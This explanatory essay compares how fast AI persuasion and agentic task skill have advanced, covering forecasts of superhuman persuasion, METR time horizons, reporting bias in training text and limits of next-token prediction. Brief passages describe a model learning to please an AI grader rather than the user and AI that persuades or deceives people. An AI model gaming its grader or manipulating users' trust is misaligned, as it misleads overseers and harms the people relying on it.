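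In Barnes's most demanding definition of persuasive AI, a person is warned that an AI avatar may lie, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI qualifies if there is about a 50% chance that the person then trusts it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% probability that this would become possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning. She gave 30% each to a companion that influences its user as much as a charismatic partner would, and to an assistant that users rely on to filter their news. She thought a lead of a year or more was unlikely for each kind of system, though she called these numbers "very made-up".

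Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more confident. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. He gave no reason. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed instead that superhuman mathematics and programming would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, but then doubted this because language models were already somewhat persuasive.

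None of these predictions depends on next-token prediction teaching models about audiences. Barnes noted that language models are good at mimicking signs of group identity and at sounding wise, skills they could learn from predicting text. But she mainly argued that feedback makes persuasion easy to train, which is a claim about post-training.

### Agents' results up to November 2026

The best-known measure of agentic competence is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and where Barnes now works. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's probability of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success.

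The table shows how this and three other measures have changed. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents in unfamiliar environments that people can solve, and the agents have to discover the rules by acting. The last two rows are estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of how often agents succeed at its staff's research tasks.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
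| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, best score | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

These gains came faster than some forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, made when the record was about five hours. A month after that forecast, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

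The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in January 2026 it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could plausibly make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

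The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rise since GPT-4 fell within this easier range, but the rest, from 30 minutes to 16 hours, is still a 32-fold increase.

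Agents do considerably worse at ordinary work than at METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times out of five. He puts Claude Mythos Preview's at 4 hours on METR's tasks. From the companies' own data, he estimates about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist in the relevant area might be up to ten times faster, but Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to be the only cause.

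Other tests of realistic work support his view. The full completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, was 20.6% in June 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Agents struggle most when the work requires judgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

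In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

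A separate METR study found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control and used the models largely as assistants.

### Why the two skills have no common scale

Persuasion trials usually report an average. If a message moves 1,000 people by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, all of them may have moved a little, or 50 may have moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest didn't move. Either result could swing a close referendum, but an AI travel agent that booked the right trip for only 50 of 1,000 customers would have failed.

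Mistakes also matter more in a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects any, its chance of completing the task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance would be about 90%. The agent could also reach 90% by noticing and fixing nine out of ten of its mistakes.

The most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg's 2025 trials succeeded even though 30% of their claims were inaccurate. By contrast, an agent that got 30% of its steps wrong and corrected none of them would complete a 22-step task about once in 2,600 attempts.

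However, real agents don't fail at a constant rate. If they did, 80% success on 16-minute tasks would imply about 8% on three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Agents may correct many of their mistakes, and some short tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

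People who depend on the results also need consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, this would require about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. If the model always got the same questions right and always failed the rest, single-attempt accuracy would also be 62.5%. Repeating the work and comparing answers would help in the first case but not in the second.

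Persuasion looks ahead when each skill is measured against professionals. AI models were more persuasive than elite debaters in the 2026 trials, at least when the models could write more and faster, while even the best models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. This order is consistent with Altman's prediction, but we can't tell whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence until the latter arrives. The trials don't show that models meet Barnes's most demanding definition, since they measured agreement on particular issues and not whether people came to trust the AI above other sources.

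The comparison with professionals also compares short conversations with long tasks. Conversations in the 2025 trials lasted nine minutes on average, and Naam estimates that Google's agents already complete 80% of nine-minute tasks. A fairer counterpart to a 16-hour software task would be running part of a referendum campaign, where a persuader has to find out what voters think, plan several messages and adjust the plan when one fails. That is also an agentic task, and o3 did badly at a much smaller version of it in the hidden games of MindGames. Persuasive skill may therefore appear to be ahead partly because it was measured on shorter tasks.

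### Cicero

Cicero, an older system that Meta introduced in 2022, had the opposite strengths. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A planner chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to suit them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty persuading or deceiving them, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy.

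Meta trained Cicero's planner partly through games against itself, which gave it feedback on whether its moves worked. The language model learned to write messages mainly by imitating human players. Cicero was therefore better at planning moves than at writing messages.

Diplomacy suits a planner unusually well because its rules specify exactly what happens for every combination of moves. An agent repairing unfamiliar software has no comparable set of rules. Meta also designed Cicero to be mostly honest, which would have limited its ability to deceive. Cicero's language model was small by current standards, so its weak persuasion is only weak evidence about today's models. But Cicero does show that systems that combine language with action don't always become persuasive first.

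### Reinforcement learning changes two things at once

Cicero's planner improved through reinforcement learning, and so have recent agents. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to this method, which works well when a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

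Barnes expected persuasion to have an advantage because feedback on it is cheap, but each ten-minute chat in her calculation would cost about $3.33. A computer can test a program without a paid human judge, which may explain why agents have improved so much on software tasks. Published work on persuasion has also used far less feedback than the 30 million conversations she imagined. The reward model in the 2025 trials learned from 56,283, less than 0.2% of that number.

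*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It links the faster pace to the expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. If that is right, post-training caused much of the recent progress, though it is unclear whether the new objective or the new data made the difference.

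Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss on text that people have written. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward R(τ) over trajectories that the model produces itself. A *trajectory* τ is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, with the results of each action.

Suppose a model is learning to repair a program. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads an error message and tries another edit, which passes. A reward then makes the successful actions more likely in future. But the trajectory also includes the result of each edit, which most published code doesn't. The model may improve because it is now trained to produce working programs instead of likely text, or because training now exposes it to the results of its own edits, or both. A higher score on METR's tasks wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

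A further complication is that changing the software around a model can greatly increase an agent's score without further training. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines this kind of agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and manages its memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

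Post-training may even reverse the supposed asymmetry. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but a model might behave this way if it had trained heavily on graded tasks and learned more about the grader than about the user. To find out whether the reward or the data is responsible, researchers would need to train at least two more models, one only to predict the tokens of the same trajectories and the other with rewards but without any new record of what its actions do.

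## How much text records about reactions and about physical consequences

When an agent repairs a program, its training record shows what each edit did. Most text contains far fewer results, because people often write down what they did or said without recording what happened as a result. If they recorded the effects of messages much more often than the effects of physical actions, a model could learn more from text about audiences than about the rest of the world, even though the loss weights every token equally.

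A researcher could measure how often text records the outcomes of actions by taking a sample of documents, marking every action, and counting how many have their outcome given in the same document. The outcome of a message is how somebody responded, and the outcome of a physical or computer action is the state that followed. The *recording rate* is the share of actions whose outcome appears. The predictive value of knowing how actions lead to outcomes depends on both this rate and the bits saved per recorded outcome.

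### A soup jar and a letter to a landlord

Suppose people write about freezing 10,000 jars of soup. Half the jars are full to the brim, and 90% of these crack. The other half have room at the top, and 10% of these crack. If every writer gave the result, knowing how freezing affects jars would save 0.53 bits per jar, or about 5,300 bits in all.

Now suppose writers mention only one in ten jars that crack and one in a hundred that don't, because an intact jar isn't worth mentioning.

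| | Jars | Cracked | Reported cracks | Reported survivals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 5,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 5 |
| Room at the top | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 45 |

People report 5.5% of the results. Cracks make up 91% of these reports, so a model that always predicts a crack does well, and information about fullness saves only 0.19 bits per report. The total saving is about 107 bits, a fiftieth of what it would be if everyone reported the result.

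For the message, suppose 10,000 tenants write to ask their landlords to repaint. Half ask politely and half threaten to move out. Landlords agree to 70% of the polite requests and 30% of the threats, so knowing how they react to each kind of letter saves about 0.12 bits per reply. If an archive keeps the replies to a quarter of the letters, regardless of the answer, the total saving is about 297 bits. This is nearly three times the saving for the jars, although jars are far more predictable than landlords. At the jars' recording rate of 5.5%, the saving would be only 65 bits, less than for the jars.

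Selective reporting can also mislead a model, because 53% of the reported jars with room at the top cracked, compared with 10% of all such jars. The model could correct for this if it knew that writers mention one in ten cracks and one in a hundred survivals. The 50 reported cracks would then imply 500 real ones, and the 45 reported survivals would imply 4,500. But exactly the same reports would appear if half of these jars cracked and writers mentioned 2% of the cracks and 1.8% of the survivals. The model couldn't tell which is true from texts about jars alone. It would need other evidence about what writers bother to mention, which is knowledge about authors.

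### Reporting bias

*Reporting bias* is the tendency of text to mention the unusual and omit the obvious. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrates it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned heads about a thousand times as often as gallbladders, though nearly everybody has both.

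They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006. Dividing mentions by accidents gives a rough idea of how much people write about each kind of crash relative to how often it happens, although the web text wasn't limited to one country or year.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
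| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 80 million | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to people writing about what interests others and leaving out what readers can infer. They take the second idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. Writers therefore tend to omit consequences that always follow and include uncertain ones. For example, someone might write that they crashed the car and it was a write-off, because a crash might have done less damage, but would rarely write "I paid for the book and then I owned it." This makes it harder to learn transitions from text, because anyone who acts relies mostly on consequences that nearly always follow.

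The omissions are also informative, because they depend on what writers expect readers to know. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", "but" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme describe earlier work that extracted rules of thumb from sentences like this. The same rules help with next-token prediction. For example, the rule that dropped glasses usually break makes "didn't" a likely continuation of "I dropped the glass, but it".

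Some knowledge hardly ever leaves even this kind of trace. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people learn some of it, such as that they can't grab an object out of reach, by handling things before they can talk. They also warn that outcomes are hard to count at scale, because an action and its result are often in different sentences. Most of their counts are of single events and properties, so the counts demonstrate the bias but don't measure how often text records the results of actions.

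### The colour of bananas

Colours are a convenient test because people can easily supply the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They also counted colour words in Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". On average, writers put a colour in front of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

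The text-trained models that Paik and colleagues tested matched the colour frequencies in the books more closely than they matched people's judgments. For objects with one typical colour, the best model chose that colour 43% of the time. Picking the colour that appeared most often with the object in the books would have done about as well.

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shapes, materials, sizes and which objects appear together. Models that had also trained on images did better, though some reporting bias remained. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, so the researchers suspected that the data mattered most. In Wikipedia, for example, the colour mentioned most often with penguins is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

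Much larger models soon did better, at least on colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models the start of a sentence about the usual colour of an object, such as a carrot, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to 11 colours. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on objects with one typical colour rose from 20% for the smallest version of GPT-3 to 82% for the largest. For Google's PaLM, it rose from 53% at 8 billion parameters to 81% at 540 billion. As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people's and slightly less with the counts from books.

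Liu and colleagues offer two less impressive explanations. The large models may have memorised longer passages that state an object's usual colour, or learned that "most" tends to introduce a typical property. But both are ways of learning about the world from text, and the second relies on how writers signal what is normal. These models are old, so the banana example is weak evidence about current systems.

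Still, colour is an easy case, because one sentence in an encyclopedia can state the colour of ripe bananas and stay true. Whether a jar cracks in the freezer depends on how full it is, what is in it and how cold the freezer gets. A model therefore has to learn a rule from many cases, which writers report selectively.

### Events that are possible but unlikely

Kauf and colleagues tested five models on sentence pairs that test knowledge of events rather than fixed properties. On average, the models gave a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one in 96% of pairs, and a likely event a higher probability than an unlikely one in 78%. People's plausibility ratings gave the expected order in 100% and 95% of these pairs, respectively.

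The impossible events usually had an object doing something only a person can do, such as a laptop buying a teacher, so the models might have learned only which nouns can be subjects. Kauf and colleagues therefore also used pairs with only people as subjects, such as an actor winning an award or a battle. The models chose the more likely event in 89% of these, compared with 99% for people. Of seven models tested on the original unlikely events, the larger ones did better, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

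Reporting bias makes these results hard to interpret, because a language model's task is to predict what people write. Buses may be on time far more often than they are late, but if people write mainly about late ones, a perfect predictor should give "the bus was late" the higher probability. That would be an error about buses only if the model also answered that they are usually late when somebody asked how often they are. Kauf and colleagues also found that word frequency and sentence length affected the models' probabilities but not people's ratings. Liu and colleagues partly avoid reporting bias by using prompts about what is true of most objects, whereas the probability of a bare sentence reflects both what happens and what people choose to report.

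### Views, likes and clicks

Text also omits many reactions to messages. Khandelwal and colleagues, a team from Adobe and several universities, object that developers strip likes, shares and replies from forum posts, and that a collection of 600,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron, which developers have used for training, doesn't show what the recipients replied. This seems overstated for replies, since an e-mail archive is likely to contain many of them as separate messages, and comment threads are common in web corpora. The missing reactions are mostly silent ones, such as opening, buying or ignoring something.

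Khandelwal and colleagues put some of these reactions back as text, so that a description of a video might end with how many people viewed it and what percentage liked it. They then fine-tuned Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model to which they had added a component for images, on data from YouTube and Twitter. The model learned to predict the reactions with the usual next-token objective. The table compares it with OpenAI models that were given only a few examples in the prompt.

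| What the model predicted | OpenAI model | Model trained on reactions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likes per view on YouTube (R²) | −0.01 (GPT-4) | 0.87 |
| Many or few likes, later tweets | 59% (GPT-3.5) | 74% |
| Many or few likes, tweets from new brands | 64% (GPT-3.5) | 98% |
| Replays of a few hidden scenes in a video | 38% (GPT-4) | 65% |
| Replays of every scene in a video | 14% (GPT-4) | 17% |

An R² of −0.01 means GPT-4 did no better than guessing the average for every video. However, the last two rows suggest that the trained model's advantage didn't come only from understanding viewers. It predicted replays well when it could see how often people had replayed the other scenes, but it barely beat GPT-4 when it had only the content. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The trained model may have learned mainly how replay counts vary over a video. The prompt about likes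 also included facts about the channel, which may predict likes better than the content does.

In one test, the text-trained GPT-3.5 predicted what share of a video's ratings were likes more accurately than the model trained on reactions. Its mean squared error was 0.03 without any examples, compared with 0.14 for the other model. Perhaps most ratings were positive and GPT-3.5 predicted that. A model can evidently learn something about reactions from text, even if text rarely records the numbers.

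Training on one audience's reactions also seemed to help the model predict another's. Khandelwal and colleagues compared a model that had already trained on YouTube reactions with one that hadn't, using data on how often groups of customers clicked on Adobe's marketing e-mails. The first reached an R² of 0.54 on new e-mails and new groups after training on only 1,000 examples of this data, while the second reached 0.50 after training on 350,000. Those 350,000 examples came from only 600 different e-mails, though, so they were less varied than their number suggests.

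Newer models are better at this kind of prediction than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But in the headline tests described earlier, a far smaller model trained on clicks beat Claude Opus 5.5, so the click records provided information that the larger model hadn't learned or didn't use.

### What kinds of page the web contains

If replies are the main record of reactions, their share of a corpus matters. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to sort web pages into 24 formats, then trained a small classifier to do the same for a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens. They also examined the effect of keeping only the best-rated pages. One widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, selects pages for educational value. Another, DCLM-fasttext, selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows the share of all tokens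 in some of these formats.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer pages | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Documentation, including source code | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

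Comments and question-and-answer pages, where people respond to each other, make up 9.1% of the cleaned corpus. Tutorials, customer support and documentation, which mostly explain how to do things, make up 5.0%. DCLM-fasttext widens the difference to 15.0% against 7.0%, while FineWeb-Edu reverses it, with 5.6% against 8.9%, so the balance depends on choices developers make before training. The shares exclude any code that developers add from other sources, so a language model may train on much more code than the table shows.

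A page's format doesn't show how many outcomes the page records. A recipe describes the result the cook should get, not one that someone actually got. Reviews often do record physical outcomes, such as a handle that came off after two weeks, and a question-and-answer page may end with a report that the third suggestion fixed the washing machine. The classifier also assigns only one format to each page, so it may count an article with a long comment section only as an article.

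The available figures don't show whether the corpus contains more reactions or more results of physical actions. The comment sections contain about 16.6 billion tokens. If comments average 100 tokens and half of them respond to an earlier one, that makes 83 million reactions. The personal blogs contain about 45.8 billion tokens. If their writers report the result of a physical action once every 500 tokens, that makes 92 million results. Either estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and improving them would require counting reactions and results in a sample of pages.

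Wettig and colleagues also trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on different mixtures of pages, using the same number of tokens each time. One mixture had more tutorials (20.3%) and academic writing (16.9%, up from 2.7%), and fewer comment sections (6.2%). Accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, rose from 71.3% to 74.1%. On Social IQa, which asks about social situations, it fell from 49.9% to 47.4%. This is weak evidence that the mix of pages affects which part of the world a model learns about. The changes are small, and the researchers designed the mixture to improve two other tests. Part of PIQA also draws on how-to websites, so the tutorials may have helped with the style of the questions as well as the physics.

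### Logs, bug reports and commit histories

Software leaves better records of consequences than most activities, because computers produce many of them automatically. A terminal log contains each command typed and the computer's response. If a developer lists the files in a folder, deletes one and lists them again, a model can predict the second list only if it takes the deletion into account. A complete log includes boring results as well as surprising ones, so it has no reporting bias. But people often publish a log because something has gone wrong, and they may paste only the last few lines.

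A good bug report says what the user did, what should have happened and what happened instead. The expected result is especially useful because people normally leave that sort of thing out. But hardly anyone files a report when a program works, so a model trained only on bug reports would predict failure far too often.

A *commit* is a saved set of changes to a program, usually with a short description. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes before they commit, so commit histories contain many changes that worked and few of the failed attempts that came first. A later commit may undo an earlier one, which implies that the earlier one caused a problem, but it often doesn't include the error message that revealed the problem.

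The three kinds of record could correct some of each other's biases if the model can connect them. When a commit and the report of the bug it fixed are in separate training documents, the model doesn't have both in its context when it predicts either. If a single document contained the report, the change and the new test results in order, the link between them would directly help the model predict the text.

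Comment threads, like terminal logs, record actions followed by responses. But a computer normally accepts or rejects every command, while a thread doesn't record the reactions of readers who stay silent, as in the earlier example of the forum post.

### What a single utterance leaves open

Some information is missing because the words themselves don't settle the question. Cheng and Cotterell, who divided uncertainty about a speaker's meaning into what context can resolve and what it can't, used this to limit how often any system can recover the meaning from the words alone. If there are |M| possible meanings and the system is right with probability p, then

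p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − h(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning given the utterance, and h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the system's guess is right. In the earlier example, "It's cold in here" had five equally likely meanings, so H(M | U) was 2.32 bits. With p = 0.2, h(p) is 0.72 and the right-hand side is 1 − (2.32 − 0.72)/2 = 0.2. Any higher value of p would break the inequality, so the formula gives the same limit as before.

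Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 lines of subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and about 20% of the lines did so. The task was to identify the pronoun from the activations of a language model that had processed only that line. A simple rule, to choose the pronoun in the line if there is one and "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time, and the limit was about 93%. None of the six models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, did much better than the rule, including three that had also trained on images. If a system identifies all the explicit pronouns correctly, the rule identifies about a quarter of the dropped ones, and no system could identify more than about two-thirds.

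They also tested descriptions of colours. A speaker saw three coloured chips and described one so that a listener could pick it out. "Darkish red" may be enough when the other chips are blue and green, but someone who sees only the words can't tell the exact shade. Again, every model stayed below the limit.

The theorem applies however much text a model has trained on, but it is narrower than the title *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* suggests. It concerns a single utterance without its context, so a language model that reads the whole scene can do better, perhaps by finding the missing pronoun two lines earlier. The analysis also leaves out conversations in which people ask each other what they meant. The theorem limits only how well a model can recover what the speaker meant. It doesn't address whether the model uses that meaning or how well it can predict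 the listener's reaction.

The limit also doesn't make communication harder to learn about than physical events, because the same split applies to any three variables. Take the sentence "I put a jar of soup in the freezer", and suppose again that half of all jars are full. The sentence leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the jar cracked. Knowing how full it was would remove 0.53 bits and leave 0.47. Somebody standing at the freezer can check how full that jar is, but a model that has only the sentence can't find out, however many other sentences it trains on.

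## Changing the objective while the data stay the same

Critics have given several reasons why next-token prediction might be a poor way to learn from text, even if text recorded every outcome. The cleanest test is to train two models with different objectives but the same size, data and amount of computing. Few studies hold all three constant.

### A prize in one of two boxes

A model trained to predict an expert's actions may go wrong when it starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shaking the foundations* that such a model treats its own actions as if the expert had chosen them.

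Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box, and a model trains on many records such as "opened box 2, found the prize". The records never mention what the expert knew. The model predicts these records perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and, given the box the expert opened, correctly predicts a prize.

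Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 2 at random, so its history reads "opened box 2". In the training records, a prize always followed those words, so the model is now certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model has calculated

P(prize | opened box 2) = 1,

but it needed

P(prize | do(open box 2)) = 1/2,

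where "do" marks an action chosen without the expert's hidden knowledge. Such an action is no evidence of where the prize is.

The delusion can persist despite bad results. In a longer version of the game with five slot machines, the best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model counts its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 33%. The choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the lack of a payout only divides them by 0.75/0.25 = 3. Each further failure on machine 3 doubles the odds again, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best as it keeps losing.

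Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of twenty plays for each way of treating actions. The deluded player, which counted its own choices as evidence, got stuck on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The other player ended up mostly on the best machine in all three. Both players used the same, exact probabilities and neither was a trained network, so differences in data, size or computing can't explain the result.

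A chatbot can have the same problem because its earlier answers become part of its context. If it guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may treat the guess as something a well-informed person wrote. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation reveals most of the hidden facts.

Their remedy is to let the model choose its own actions during training while an expert shows the right action at each step. The loss is still the cross-entropy on the expert's action, but the histories now contain the model's choices, so the remedy requires new data. No number of recorded demonstrations can replace the live expert, because they leave out the reasons for the expert's actions. A different loss on the same records would have the same problem, so self-delusion is stronger evidence of a problem with the data than of one with the objective.

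### Learning to experiment by imitation

Suppose the expert doesn't know where the prize is, but knocks on box 1 and listens for a croak. The records now contain the knock, what the expert heard, and the box the expert then opened. A model that imitates the knock will get a real answer and can open the right box. Its own knock isn't false evidence about where the prize is, because the expert also knocked without knowing.

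*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in larger worlds. In the simplest, five variables influenced each other in a pattern that changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the expert's actions.

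In the training episodes, variable D never affected variable E. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the model had to run the experiments itself. It still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had given E its highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the model learned to experiment only on those, even when that combination of five was new.

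This worked when the training records included experiments and their results, and the model could run its own experiments when it was used. Harder tasks also required explanations. In one, the model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, and it learned much better if it also had to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model with no post-training, managed a text version of this task after four worked examples. It could identify the right feature even if that feature had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

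The worlds were small, and the transformer had so much data that it never saw the same episode twice. Lampinen and colleagues expect training that lets a model act to give more robust results. Their study shows that prediction can be enough, but not that it is the best choice, because they didn't compare imitation with another objective on equal terms. They also point out that internet text contains scientific articles and descriptions of debugging, which record what people tried and what happened.

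### A shortcut on a star-shaped graph

Another objection concerns teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding text at every step of training. Critics often warn that small errors will add up once the model has to continue from its own output. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reply that this assumes the model has learned to predict well, in which case a program that checks the model's output and backtracks might correct the errors. They looked for a task on which the training itself fails.

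Their task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several arms that start from one central point. For example, a star with two arms might be

7 → 12 → 40 → 3
7 → 25 → 61 → 88

The prompt lists the six connections in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 88. The correct answer is "7, 25, 61, 88". It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 61 leads to 88, only 25 leads to 61, and only 7 leads to 25. But next-token training tends to go like this:

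1. When the model has to predict 61, its context already contains the correct "7, 25". It only needs to find the connection that starts with 25, and can ignore the goal.
2. The model learns this shortcut quickly. The later tokens then have almost no loss left, so they no longer help it to learn anything else.
3. The 25 after the 7 is still hard to predict, because two connections start with 7. To choose between them, the model has to trace the path back from the goal.
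4. The only remaining feedback is whether it got this one token right. If it gets most of the backward steps right but one wrong, it does no better than by guessing. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 would work.

The best possible next-token predictor solves this task, but gradient descent doesn't find that predictor. Low predictive value doesn't explain the failure. A model that guesses the arm has a loss of 1 bit on that token with two arms and 2.3 bits with five, and tracing the path back would remove all of that loss.

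Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and the recurrent network Mamba on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, all three picked the right arm about as often as chance, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth with five. When the researchers placed a model on a random arm, it usually followed that arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the same pattern during training. The model's accuracy on the hard token rose on the training graphs, because it memorised them, but stayed at chance on new ones.

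Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the objective to block the shortcut. They replaced the correct answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and a pretrained GPT-2 learned the later steps of the path before the earlier ones. In most cases, however, the models couldn't even fit the training data.

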